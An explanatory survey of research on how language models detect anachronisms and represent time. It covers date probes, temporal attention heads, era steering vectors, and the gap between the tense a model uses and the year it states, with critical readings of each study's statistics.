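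This shows that knowledge of later words survives fine-tuning. It does not show that the fine-tuned model would fail to flag such a word, because a sentence about the police towing cars could not have been written in 1820 anyway, and "pound" is the sensible way to finish it.

The test also shows why a dictionary's dates can't settle every case. The model trained from scratch on 1750–1820 ranked "line" 14th among possible words to complete "the end of the line" in a sentence that used the phrase figuratively, a use the dictionary first records in 1948. The exact phrase did not appear in the model's training text, but people already wrote of family lines that ended. A detector that relied on the dictionary would wrongly treat this unrecorded phrase as impossible for 1820.

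A better method may be to train models on separate periods and compare how well each predicts the same word. In a sentence about a conversation "in the station at Fort Wayne", models trained on text from after the railways spread predict the word "station" much better than models trained on earlier text. A word that a model of a later period predicts well, but a model of the claimed period predicts poorly, is a good candidate for an anachronism. The researchers used this comparison to find words whose meaning had changed, and did not measure how many planted anachronisms it would catch.

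A model trained mainly on modern text can't spot anachronisms by looking for improbable wording, because it assigns lower probability to old prose than to modern prose. Underwood and colleagues measured this by comparing the probability a model gave to a real period answer with the probabilities it gave to several wrong or anachronistic ones. On fill-in-the-blank questions, Qwen 2.5 72B gave the real answer the highest probability only 10.8% of the time, which is worse than choosing at random, even though the prompt specified the period. Underwood and colleagues point out that the answers were long enough for their style to decide the result, and such a model gives modern wording the highest probability.

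*Structural Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example of the same pull towards the present in a model's writing. A model asked to reproduce entries from the 1911 edition of Roget's *Thesaurus* filled the heading "Dextrality" with words for skill, such as "adroitness" and "nimble". The 1911 entry is about the right-hand side and has words like "starboard".

For attitudes, the best evidence comes from the scoring of *Chronologic*. Claude Sonnet 5 compared pairs of answers and judged which fitted the historical context better, and the resulting scores agreed with human readers' choices 68.9% of the time. Two human readers agreed with each other about as often, so it's hard to say how much of the disagreement came from the model's errors. But the model was given a list of likely faults that people had written for each question, so it was applying their observations at least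 as much as making its own.

Vision models show a similar split between objects and style. In *Synthetic History* (2025), three of them agreed about smartphones in supposedly historical scenes but disagreed about clothing.

### Noticing without being asked

Unlike ordinary documents, the tests with presidents indicate that something may be impossible and exactly which two things to compare. To notice an anachronism in an ordinary document, a model has to have some estimate of the document's date, recall when each thing in it first appeared and compare the dates, usually while doing another job such as writing a summary.

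A model can know the relevant dates and still fail to notice what does not belong in a period. In one of their sorting experiments, Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman used only events that GPT-4.1 had dated to the correct year when asked about each one alone. It put five such events in the right order in only 45% of trials. In *AnachroBench*, Park, Lim and colleagues (2026) inserted modern objects into old photographs and found a similar gap. Even when GPT-4o had confirmed that the object was there, it accepted about a quarter of the altered scenes as consistent with the period. On 84 difficult pairs of photographs, six models mentioned the object in 94.3% of their correct explanations but in only 8.5% of their wrong ones.

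Some questions in *Chronologic* come closer to testing whether models notice anachronisms in text without being prompted. One asks for the main advantage of the ferrite rod antenna, from the perspective of a radio handbook published in 1924. These antennas came later, so the right response is that there isn't enough information to answer. Nothing in the question indicates that its premise is wrong. The benchmark's knowledge and inference category has 234 questions, including 62 of this kind. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.1% on the whole category, so even if all of its errors were on these 62, it would still have gotten about 85% of them right. GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 65.0% on the whole category.

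That is good evidence that recent models can catch a false premise about a date. However, the prompt states the year and asks for an answer that reflects what people knew then, so the model doesn't have to estimate the date or decide that it matters. Writing period prose is harder still for models. Reasoning models produce weak imitations, which they mostly reject when Underwood and colleagues show them genuine period prose alongside.

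None of these studies directly tested whether models notice a word that doesn't belong in a period. A direct test would plant one word from a later period in an otherwise convincing old letter, ask a model to summarize the letter, and check whether the model mentioned the word and whether its estimate of the letter's date changed.

It isn't obvious how far one out-of-place word should change an estimate of when a text was written. Take a letter dated 1912 that mentions penicillin, which got its name in 1929. Suppose, using invented numbers throughout, that before reaching the word, a reader thinks the letter is 95% likely to be genuine, 4% likely to be a later letter with the wrong date, and 1% likely to be from a modern novel. Suppose also that "penicillin" appears in one in 100,000 transcripts of genuine 1912 letters, through a copying mistake or a later note, in one in 1,000 later letters,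 and in one in 500 fictional ones. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the letter is genuine falls to about 14%, while the probability of a wrong date rises to 58% and that of fiction to 29%.

A reader who started out almost certain of the date would reach a different conclusion from the same word. If the chance of a wrong date is only 0.01% instead of 4%, and the difference is added to the chance that the letter is genuine, fiction becomes the most likely explanation, at about 67%. Gemini 3 seems to have made this kind of error when it dismissed Andrej Karpathy's articles from 2025 as fakes instead of revising its estimate of the year.

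## How historical periods are represented inside a model

The tests so far evaluate models by what they write. When a developer publishes a model's parameters, researchers can also record the numbers the model computes as it reads, and alter them to see how the output changes.

A model's activations are the numbers it computes as it processes text. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. Attention heads, one kind of component in a layer, copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. Multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs, process each token's vector separately. In Llama 2 7B, a model from 2023, each vector has 4,096 numbers and passes through 32 layers.

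A linear probe estimates some property, such as a date, from the activations. It multiplies each number in the vector $h$ by a weight and adds up the results:

$$\hat{y} = w \cdot h + b$$

To fit a probe for dates, a researcher runs thousands of names with known dates through the model, then chooses the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ that bring the estimates $\hat{y}$ closest to the true dates. The researcher judges the probe by its accuracy on new names. To steer the model, the researcher adds a steering vector to the activations while the model is writing and looks for changes in the text. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about dates, while successful steering shows that changing the activations in a certain way changes the output.

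### Probes for dates

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) fitted probes to the Llama 2 models to estimate three kinds of date. The table gives R², which is 1 for perfect estimates and 0 for estimates no better than always guessing the average date.

| What the probe estimated | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Year of death of historical figures, 1000 BC to AD 2000 | 0.785 | 0.835 |
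| Release date of songs, films and books, 1950 to 2020 | 0.788 | 0.885 |
| Publication date of *New York Times* headlines, 2010 to 2020 | 0.564 | 0.746 |

More flexible probes did hardly any better than linear ones. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as strong evidence that the models represent time linearly, so that moving in one direction through the activations corresponds to moving forward in time.

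In "Language Models Represent Space and Time", Gurnee and Tegmark warned that a model may not use the information that a probe finds, so they looked for individual neurons that tracked dates. One neuron in Llama 2 7B had a correlation of 0.77 with release dates. They gave the model the titles of a famous song, film and book, each followed by "was written in 19", and set this neuron to different values. This changed the decade the model predicted in all three cases.

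Much of the probes' success doesn't require a language model. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) repeated the test on historical figures with static word vectors, which are fixed lists of numbers that summarize which other words each word usually appears near. R² for the year of death was between 0.42 and 0.57, depending on the set of vectors. With vectors for whole Wikipedia entries, it was 0.80, compared with 0.82 for Llama 2 7B on the same people. None of these methods could put people from the same century in chronological order. People from one century share a vocabulary of wars, titles and institutions, and a probe can find the right century from that alone.

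Llama 2 still outperformed the static vectors in one test. Barenholtz split the death years into five blocks and left out each one in turn while fitting the probe. For all the left-out people together, R² was 0.19 for Llama 2 and below zero for the static vectors. Barenholtz also didn't test the neuron result, which is the better evidence that the model uses what the probes find.

A more basic limitation for dating texts is that Gurnee and Tegmark's probes, like the system that dated Wikipedia biographies, mostly date a text's subject and not its language. Only the headlines have a date of writing, and Gurnee and Tegmark selected headlines about events that a reader could place in time.

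### How a stated year changes an answer

In *The Other Mind*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) found that typically about 1% of a model's neurons respond much more strongly to a number when the prompt calls it a year.

In *Does Time Have Its Place?*, Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025) looked for the attention heads that matter for facts that change over time, such as which team an athlete played for in 1999. They estimated how much each connection in the model contributed to the right answer. A few heads, which they call temporal heads, mattered for nearly all of these facts but not for unchanging ones, such as the colour of a fruit's flesh. The table shows the average probability of the right answer before and after they switched these heads off.

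| Model | Heads switched off | Changing facts | Unchanging facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 2 | 29.7% → 25.6% | 61.8% → 61.7% |
| Qwen1.5 7B Chat | 1 | 22.4% → 19.8% | 62.7% → 62.6% |
| Phi-3 mini | 1 | 35.4% → 26.0% | 59.8% → 60.6% |

The heads also responded, though less strongly, when the prompt contained "In the year the Summer Olympics were held in Athens" instead of "2004". In one example, Park and colleagues copied a temporal head's output from prompts that the model answered correctly and added it to one the model got wrong. The model's answer changed from Vladimir Putin to Dmitry Medvedev, who was president that year.

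So these heads do something specific to time. But without these heads, the models still kept between 73% and 88% of their score on facts that change over time, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the heads are "primarily responsible" for this kind of knowledge.

Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, studied how information about the year moves from the prompt to the answer. They gave four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters prompts like "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", where the answer is Real Madrid for 2010 and Juventus for 2020. They blocked attention from certain tokens to the year, nine layers at a time, and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell.

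The year in the prompt affected the model's answer by two routes. In the first, the vectors for the name's tokens pick up information about the year in the early and middle layers, so the vector for the last part of the name already favours the right club. When Niwa and colleagues copied this vector from a prompt with one year into the same prompt with another year, the first year's answer became more likely and the second year's became less likely. The answers for other years hardly changed. In the second route, the vector for the last token of the prompt, here "for", picks up information about the year directly, and MLPs in the upper layers turn it into a preference for one answer.

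The effects of the two routes are roughly additive, and together they account for 69% to 90% of the year's influence, depending on the model. For questions about who held which office, most of the combined effect came through the name, while for questions about sports teams, most came through the direct route. The year's influence is spread out, which may be why switching off one or two heads does limited damage.

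The year in a prompt changes the vector for a person's name, mostly in ways specific to that name, which matters for steering. Niwa and colleagues tested this by comparing two ways of changing a name's vector in a 2020 prompt, such as Ronaldo's. Replacing it with the same name's vector from the 2010 prompt recovered 24% to 38% of the gap between the two years' answers. Adding the average difference between the two years, measured on other people, recovered at most 10%. The two methods would have had the same effect if the difference were the same for everybody.

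This result covers only the years 2010 to 2020, in English prompts where the year comes first. Because every prompt states a year, the result doesn't show how a model internally encodes the year it assumes when a prompt doesn't give one.

### The Time Travel Engine

A single vector may still work for a whole historical period, because many features of old prose don't depend on the subject. An, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Time Travel Engine*, tried to steer models into other eras so that both their style and their knowledge changed. They used four eras for each language:

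| Era | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 450–1150 | 12th century BC–3rd century AD |
| Middle | 1150–1500 | 4th–12th century |
| Early Modern | 1500–1700 | 13th–early 20th century |
| Modern | 1700–present | early 20th century–present |

The eras come from the history of each language and are far longer than the periods in most of the experiments above. For example, a letter from 1712 and an email from 2025 are both Modern English.

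To get a vector for an era, An and colleagues first instructed the model to write as someone from that era. It did 15 tasks, such as describing a spring morning, explaining how to treat a fever, and saying what a paper-thin object that shows faces and distant scenes might be. The model then did the same tasks as a modern writer. The era vector is the difference between the average activations:

$$v_t = \text{mean}(h \mid \text{era } t) - \text{mean}(h \mid \text{Modern})$$

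Because the tasks are the same on both sides, their subject matter should largely cancel out, leaving the model's own representation of the era. That representation may be wrong, so An and colleagues also made a second version that mixes in average activations from real historical texts.

Next they fitted a curve through the eras. They reduced the vectors to a few dimensions, numbered the eras in order, and fitted a smooth curve $z(t)$ to the four points. They then converted points on the curve back into full vectors:

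$$v(t) = \mu + U z(t)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of the four vectors and $U$ contains the retained directions. The curve gives a vector for any value of $t$, including 1.5, which is halfway between two eras.

To steer the model, they changed its activations as it wrote:

$$h' = h + \lambda \lVert h \rVert \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

Dividing $v$ by its length $\lVert v \rVert$ keeps only its direction, and multiplying by $\lVert h \rVert$ scales the push to the size of the activations. An and colleagues set $\lambda$ between 0.05 and 0.15. If $h$ has length 200 and $\lambda$ is 0.1, the push has length 20.

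Steering a model towards an older form of English clearly changes its style. When Qwen2.5-14B-Base was steered towards Early Modern English and asked how to live a good life, its answer began "Thou shalt know thyselfe first, then seeke vertue". In another example, steering with the Old English vector unexpectedly produced a Chinese poem in response to an English request for a poem about a winter storm. Either this is a misprint or the Old English direction partly represents "old" in any language.

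An and colleagues also computed the vectors from 80% of their historical texts and measured how well the steered model predicted the other 20%. The model generally predicted a text best when steered with a vector from the same era. This is good evidence that the vectors contain information about how people actually wrote, and not only the model's clichés.

### Does the curve help?

To test knowledge, An and colleagues asked steered models questions such as "Who are famous philosophers?" and looked up the date of every person or thing in the answers. The future leakage rate is the share that comes from after the target era:

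$$\text{leakage} = \frac{\text{number of entities from after the era}}{\text{number of entities}}$$

A model steered to 1600 that lists Plato, Aquinas, Kant and Sartre has a leakage rate of 50%. The table gives average leakage over the three older eras.

| Model | Simple vector | Simple vector with real texts | Curve | Curve with real texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Base | 0.338 | 0.428 | 0.324 | 0.260 |
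| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 0.370 | 0.299 | 0.364 | 0.356 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.187 | 0.307 | 0.316 | 0.420 |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 0.260 | 0.331 | 0.329 | 0.449 |

An and colleagues emphasize the first row, where leakage falls from 0.338 with the simple vector to 0.260 with the curve and real texts. The curve alone lowers leakage only to 0.324. For Llama and Gemma, the simple vector is the best of the four methods, and the curve with real texts is the worst. An and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning simplifies the representation of time, so a curve is no longer needed. This is possible, but they tested only one model without instruction tuning.

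The scores also vary widely from answer to answer. The standard deviations are 0.319 for the curve with real texts and 0.357 for the simple vector, about four times the 0.078 difference between the averages. If the answers were independent, each method would need about 150 of them for that difference to reach twice its standard error.

It's also unclear why the curve should improve the scores. They are for the Old, Middle and Early Modern eras, all points that An and colleagues fitted the curve to. Four points span at most three dimensions, so a curve that kept three dimensions and passed exactly through the points would give back the original vectors. Any real improvement must come from what the fitting discarded, which might be noise. The curve's main advantage is that it can represent dates between the eras, which these scores don't test.

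An and colleagues' other argument for a curve is a plot of Qwen2.5-14B-Base's activations, in which the eras line up in order along a smooth arc. This is weak evidence because there are only four eras, and four points placed at random along a line would be in order, in one direction or the other, one time in 12. A smooth arc can also result from simple patterns in which words occur together. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, found one for historical years in word vectors trained on Wikipedia. They proved that such a curve appears whenever the tendency of two years to occur together depends only on how far apart they are and falls off exponentially with that distance.

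Steering along a straight line may be enough even where the representation is curved. Gupta and Shenk (2026), in *Time in the Residual Stream*, compared straight and curved steering in seven models, using durations from one day to 500 years. At most depths, they found no meaningful difference in how natural the resulting activations were. This matches the results for Llama and Gemma, although the study tested durations rather than eras.

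### A problem with the scores

An and colleagues also report a precision rate, the share of entities that come from the target era or earlier. Every entity is either later than the era or not, so leakage and precision should add up to 1. For Qwen2.5-14B-Base, the sums are 0.867 with the curve and real texts (0.260 + 0.607) and 0.700 with the simple vector (0.338 + 0.362).

The most likely explanation is that some answers contained nothing An and colleagues could date, so they scored zero on both measures. This is consistent with the totals, none of which is above 1. If so, about 30% of the answers with the simple vector contained nothing datable, and a method can lower its leakage by making the model incoherent. If we count only the datable answers, leakage would be about 30% for the curve with real texts and 48% for the simple vector, which makes the curve look better for this model.

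The evidence is weaker for the claim that Chinese and English share one representation of history. An and colleagues rotated the vectors from one language to align with the other's, then used them to steer the model in the second language. With the curve and real texts, leakage was only 0.196, but precision was 0.371. Together these leave more than 40% of the total unaccounted for, so much of the low leakage may come from answers with no datable content.

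High precision is easy on some of the questions. For example, Plato counts as correct for 1600, and an unsteered model asked for famous philosophers would probably name him first. The tables don't give an unsteered model's scores for the same old eras, so it's hard to tell how much of the limit on knowledge comes from steering.

### Taking the style out

The most interesting experiment asks whether an era vector changes what the model treats as known or only how it writes. An and colleagues collected sentences with the same meaning in the style of each era. "Time waits for no one", for example, has a Middle English counterpart that begins "Tyme abideth noon". From the differences in activations between the old and modern versions, they found the main directions of style. They then subtracted the part of the era vector that lies along those directions:

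$$v_{\text{rest}} = v - \text{proj}_{\text{style}}(v)$$

If archaic style alone limited the model's knowledge, steering with $v_{\text{rest}}$ should restore modern knowledge. The table shows leakage before and after the subtraction. An and colleagues used different questions here, so the numbers aren't comparable with the earlier ones.

| Model | Simple vector | Curve with real texts |
|---|---|---|
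| Qwen2.5-14B-Base | 0.290 → 0.299 | 0.193 → 0.169 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 0.335 → 0.324 | 0.384 → 0.345 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.140 → 0.156 | 0.193 → 0.216 |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 0.186 → 0.245 | 0.276 → 0.359 |

For Qwen2.5-14B-Base, the limit still held. Leakage with the curve fell from 0.193 to 0.169, but the standard deviations were about 0.2, so it is safer to read this as no change. For Gemma, leakage rose with every method. Across all four models and four methods, it rose in 11 of 16 cases, though often by very little.

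Finding no change would still be important, since it would mean that something other than style keeps the later knowledge out. But the steering formula makes this result harder to interpret because it scales every vector to the same length. If An and colleagues also used it for $v_{\text{rest}}$, removing the style part made the rest of the vector stronger. For example, if a vector of length 1 has a style part of length 0.8 and the rest has length 0.6, the formula scales the rest up from 0.6 to 1 after the style part is removed. A fairer comparison would keep the rest at its original strength.

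The subtraction may also leave some style behind. It removes only the main directions, and An and colleagues acknowledge that style and meaning can interact in ways that subtraction can't separate.

Another problem with this test is that low leakage means different things on different questions. One question asks, in part, "what are the main methods for treating diseases today?" Low leakage there could mean that the model has taken the older era as its present. Other questions ask explicitly about the modern era, so low leakage on them means that steering has stopped the model from answering.

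For Qwen2.5-14B-Base with the curve and real texts, removing the style part of the vector clearly increased leakage in the Old era, while the Middle and Early Modern eras stayed stable or improved. An and colleagues conclude that for the distant past, the model's sense of era is tied to writing style. One possible explanation is that an answer starting in Old English already contains many era cues, which make a modern name very unlikely to follow. Removing the style part leaves fewer of these cues.

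An and colleagues choose the era and push the model's activations towards it, so even a perfect version of this experiment would show only what researchers can induce in a model. A model reading an undated letter with "hath" and "thyselfe" in it has to infer the era from the words, and these results don't show that its activations then move along the same vector. The test on held-out historical texts comes closest, because adding the vector improves the model's predictions of real prose. That improvement also suggests that the model hadn't fully inferred the era from the text, since otherwise adding the vector would have helped little.

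## What year a model takes it to be when nobody says

An era vector moves a model towards a period that researchers have picked. In ordinary use nobody picks one, and a short prompt may contain no date and hardly any era cues. The model still has to write as if some year were the present, because English verbs have tenses. "In 1998 there" calls for "was" or "were", and "In 2090 there" calls for "will". Van Adrichem and colleagues used this to infer which year a model treats as the present, and compared it with the year the model gives when asked directly. After post-training the two years are usually close, but they come from different stages of training, and methods that change one have little effect on the other.

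### The year at which the tense changes

The prompts have the form "In [year] there", and the measurement uses the probabilities of five possible next words. "Was" and "were" count as past, while "is", "are" and "will" count as present or future. The last three go together because a sentence that starts "In 2025 there is" may continue with "an election scheduled", which is about the future. In every base model tested, these five words had over 90% of the probability on average. The associative current year is the first year $y$ in a chosen range for which

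$$P(\text{was}) + P(\text{were}) < P(\text{is}) + P(\text{are}) + P(\text{will})$$

The table works through an example with invented probabilities.

| Year in the prompt | was | were | is | are | will | Past | Present or future |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 48% | 34% | 6% | 5% | 1% | 82% | 12% |
| 2021 | 38% | 27% | 12% | 10% | 5% | 65% | 27% |
| 2022 | 30% | 20% | 17% | 14% | 11% | 50% | 42% |
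| 2023 | 22% | 15% | 20% | 16% | 20% | 37% | 56% |
| 2024 | 12% | 8% | 18% | 15% | 41% | 20% | 74% |

The past tense is more likely than the alternatives for years through 2022 and less likely from 2023 on, so this model's associative current year is 2023. Even so, the most likely single word after "In 2023 there" is "was", so a model can often use the past tense for its own associative current year.

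Van Adrichem and colleagues measured what year 13 base models, with 1 to 20 billion parameters, take it to be when no date is given. They compared their approach with an older method, which picks the month whose version of Wikipedia articles the model predicts best, as measured by perplexity (lower perplexity means better prediction).

| Base models | Training cutoff | Associative current year | Perplexity estimate |
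|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia (three sizes), GPT-NeoX 20B, GPT-J 6B | September 2020 | 2019 or 2020 | March 2020 |
| OLMo 7B | early 2023 | 2022 | early 2020 |
| Falcon-RW 7B | early 2023 | 2021 | January 2020 |
| RedPajama 7B | June 2023 | 2021 | June 2019 |
| OLMo2 1B | December 2023 | 2023 | October 2018 |
| OLMo2 7B | December 2023 | 2024 | September 2018 |
| Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 | 2022 | November 2020 or May 2019 |

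On average, the associative current year was 0.85 years from the training cutoff, and the perplexity estimate was 2.71 years from it. The first figure is limited evidence that the associative year follows the cutoff, because all the cutoffs fall in either 2020 or 2023, and guessing "2023" for every model would give an average error of only 1.15 years. The lack of overlap between the two groups is better evidence. The models with a 2020 cutoff changed tense at 2019 or 2020, and the others changed between 2021 and 2024.

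Eight of the 13 estimates were too early and only one was too late. This may be because most text that looks back on a year appears after the year ends. A model whose data stops in 2023 was trained on fairly little text that puts 2022 in the past.

Adding a month to the prompt lowered the average error slightly, to 0.75 years. More than half of the remaining error came from OLMo2 7B, which didn't change tense until January 2029. Without that model, the average error would be under five months.

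Six other openings, such as "In the magic show in [year], there magically", produced the same kind of shift from past to present tense. Another test put the verb before the year and compared the probabilities of "The mood was celebratory in 2015" and "The mood is celebratory in 2015". Both versions became more probable as the year approached the training cutoff, and both dropped sharply after it. Because both dropped, the test mainly shows that the models predict text will mention years before the cutoff, and it is weaker evidence about tense.

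### Tense and the training data

The Allen Institute for AI publishes OLMo2's training data as well as the model, so researchers can look in the data for the source of the year the model assumes. OLMo2 was pre-trained first on a very large collection of web text, then on a smaller, higher-quality mix. Van Adrichem and colleagues sampled both and counted verbs in two ways. One count covered only the exact phrase "In [year] there" followed by one of the five verbs. The other covered any sentence that contained both "in [year]" and one of the verbs. They then found the year at which the tense changed in these counts.

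| | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo2 1B | 2021 | 2023 |
| OLMo2 7B | 2022 | 2024 |
| Exact phrase, counted in the data | 2020 | 2024 |
| Same sentence, counted in the data | 2017 | 2023 |

The year the models assumed stayed between 2020 and 2022 throughout the first stage of training, moved to 2023 or 2024 in the second, and stayed there through post-training. The probabilities for individual years also resembled the counts. Their cross-entropy with the exact-phrase counts was 0.12 to 0.40 lower than with a baseline that used the same mix of tenses for every year.

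So the associative current year depends on how much text from each period is in the data, and the comparatively small second stage was enough to move it by two years. The measure doesn't necessarily show what a model believes about the date, because the word counts also have an associative current year, and they have no beliefs.

### The year a model gives when asked

The declarative current year is the average of the years a model gives in answer to ten prompts, rounded to a whole number. Base models get text to continue, such as "Today, the year is", and post-trained models get questions or instructions, such as "As of today, what is the year?" The model always picks its most probable next token. The table shows how the answer changed for OLMo2 1B. Confidence is the probability the model assigned to the year it gave.

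| OLMo2 1B | Average year | Standard deviation across prompts | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first stage of pre-training | 2015 | 2.3 | 4.3% |
| After the second stage | 2011 | 15.0 | 6.1% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 2023 | 0.0 | 60.0% |

At the end of pre-training, the same model changed tense at 2023 but gave 2011 as the year. These results don't necessarily conflict, because a base model that continues "Write a story. Story: The year is" predicts how a story might open, and a story can be set in any year.

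Supervised fine-tuning makes the answer definite. The fine-tuned OLMo2 models give 2023, which is also the most common year after the word "In" in their fine-tuning data. In the pre-training data, the most common year after "In" is 2008 for the first stage and 2010 for the second. Van Adrichem and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with altered data to test whether the years in the fine-tuning data matter, or only the practice in following instructions.

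The researchers first removed every example that contained a number of 1000 or more, which left 76% of the data. The resulting model gave 2021 every time it gave a year, with a confidence of 19%. A control model fine-tuned on the full data gave 2023 with a confidence of 47.5%. They conclude that learning to follow instructions is enough to make a model's answers agree with each other, and that the years in the data determine the exact answer. The second conclusion is better supported than the first, because the base model and the fine-tuned models received different prompts, so some of the improvement in agreement could come from asking a clear question.

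In the other experiment, they added the same amount to every number from 1000 to 9999 in the fine-tuning data. With a shift of 200, for example, 2023 became 2223. They made eight models with shifts from −35 to +200. Seven gave exactly the shifted year, and the eighth gave 2030 instead of 2029. Five of the eight didn't give a year for every prompt, though.

A developer can change a model's answer to "what year is it?" through fine-tuning data alone. This matters for studies that use the question to detect a broader change in the model. For example, *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) uses it to check whether fine-tuning has given a model a nineteenth-century persona.

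### How the model computes each year

The two years also seem to depend on different computations. For tense, van Adrichem and colleagues looked for a single direction in OLMo2 7B's activations that controls which tense comes next. They ran the model on one prompt, such as "In 2090, there", and replaced part of its activations with the corresponding part from another prompt, such as "In 1960, there". If $u$ is a direction of length 1, the new activations are

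$$h' = h_{2090} + (u \cdot h_{1960} - u \cdot h_{2090})\, u$$

This changes only the 2090 prompt's position along $u$. If the next word then changes from "will" to "was", the direction carries the information that determines the tense. A training procedure searched for the best direction at each layer and token, using about 20,000 pairs of prompts with years from 1000 to 4000.

The search found such a direction at the last token of the year, in layers 4 to 22 of the model's 32. A random direction gave the expected tense in 14% of pairs. Changing nothing gives the same score, because both years take the same tense in that share of pairs. The same search in an untrained network with random parameters got 0%. Copying from prompts without a year, such as "In Amsterdam there", also mostly failed.

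Copying from arithmetic worked better. When the replacement came from a number in a sum, such as the 1945 in "7 * 8 + 1945 is", the tense changed as expected more than 90% of the time in five early layers, but this fell to 35% by layer 22. So the direction probably represents the size of any number that looks like a year in the early layers and becomes specific to dates later. All the four-digit numbers in those sums were 2001 or lower, so the test could only show shifts towards the past tense.

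The direction represents where the year in the prompt falls on a scale from past to future, not which year is current. If the model has anything like a record of the current year, it is the point on that scale where later layers switch tense, which this experiment didn't isolate.

For the declarative year, they switched off attention or MLP outputs at one token and in five layers at a time, and measured how much this changed the model's preference for the first three digits of its original answer, such as "202". They did this for four kinds of prompt, which asked for either today's date or the current year, as either a question or a label to complete, such as "Current year:". Within each kind, the same tokens and layers mattered for all ten versions of the prompt, but there was no common pattern across the four kinds. The first token often had the most influence, even when it had nothing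 to do with time, probably because attention heads tend to give a lot of weight to the first token of any text.

Van Adrichem and colleagues conclude that the declarative year has no consistent mechanism, but their comparison with tense isn't quite even. Nearly all the tense prompts used one template, while the declarative prompts differed in both keywords and format. The results support the claim that the four kinds of question don't share an obvious pathway with each other or with tense. They are weaker evidence that no shared representation exists, because the researchers used their more sensitive method, a trained search for a direction, only on tense.

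### Trying to move both years

If a model had one internal setting for the current year, changing it should change both the tense the model uses and the year it gives when asked. The easiest way to try this is to state a date in the prompt. Van Adrichem and colleagues gave two fine-tuned versions of OLMo2 1B the system prompt "The current year is [target year]", using every year from 1900 to 2250. One version had ordinary fine-tuning, and the other was fine-tuned with the system prompt "The current year is 2023", so it had some training on stated dates.

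| | Ordinary fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with a stated year |
|---|---|---|
| Declarative year matches the target | 50.7% | 94.6% |
| Average error of the declarative year | 6.82 years | 0.45 years |
| Associative year matches the target | 1.4% | 1.7% |

The 1.7% is six of the 351 target years. The associative year stayed between 2019 and 2030 whatever date the prompt stated. A model told it is 1950 will therefore give the year as 1950 but still prefer "was" after "In 1990 there".

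The researchers ran the same test on nine models from two more recent families, Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5.

| Model | Declarative year matches | Associative year matches |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 28.8% | 1.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 23.1% | 39.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 31.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.6% | 25.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 0.8B | 57.0% | 0.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 34.5% | 36.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 100% | 0.6% |
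| Qwen 3.5 9B | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 100% | 53.3% |

Tense is still harder to move than the direct answer overall, but the result is less uniform than for OLMo2 1B. Across these nine models, the average match is about 64% for the declarative year and 21% for the associative year. However, tense matched the stated date more often than the direct answer did in Gemma 3 4B, by about 17 percentage points, and in Qwen 3.5 2B, by about 2. Qwen 3.5 27B changed tense at exactly the right year for 187 of the 351 targets, so its tense often did follow the stated date. An exact match is also a strict standard, since a model told it is 1950 that changes tense at 1951 counts as a miss. The largest of these models has 27 billion parameters, so tense may follow a stated date more often in the leading commercial models.

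Changing the parameters gave a clearer separation. The next table shows the results for OLMo2 1B when no date is stated, with the declarative year first and the associative year second in each cell. The first method is the fine-tuning on shifted years described above. The other two edit the model's parameters directly, one to change how it completes "The current year is" and the other to change which tense goes with which year.

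| Target year | Fine-tuning on shifted years | Edit aimed at the declarative year | Edit aimed at tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 1988, 2020 | 1988, 2023 | 2023, 1988 |
| 2005 | 2005, 2020 | 2005, 2023 | 2023, 1999 |
| 2008 | 2008, 2020 | 2008, 2022 | 2023, 2005 |
| 2017 | 2017, 2020 | 2017, 2022 | 2022, 2017 |
| 2029 | 2030, 2029 | 2029, 2022 | 2023, 2029 |
| 2041 | 2041, 2040 | 2041, 2020 | 2023, 2041 |
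| 2058 | 2058, 2050 | 2058, 2022 | 2023, 2060 |
| 2223 | 2223, 2022 | 2223, 2020 | 2022, 2223 |

Each edit reliably changed the year it targeted and hardly affected the other, which is the best evidence that the two are separate. But the edit to tense trained the model on phrases such as "During 1995 she" for 80% of the years between the old present and the new one. For a target of 2223, it therefore changed the tense of about 160 years individually rather than resetting one stored date.

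Fine-tuning on shifted years moved the year at which the model's tense changes forward by decades, but never back before 2020. Van Adrichem and colleagues' figures show the associative year reaching 2050 for a target of 2058, although they describe it as collapsing to about 2020 for targets far from the original. Moving the change forward is probably easier because pre-training contains little text about 2040 to override, whereas moving it back to 1988 means overriding an enormous number of sentences that put the 1990s and 2000s in the past.

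To explain why stating a date in the prompt doesn't change the tense a model uses, they cite Karkada and colleagues, who found that the arrangement of dates in a model can survive changes to the training data. For example, months still form a circle in word vectors after every sentence that mentions two months is removed. That result is about training data, so it only indirectly supports a claim about prompts.

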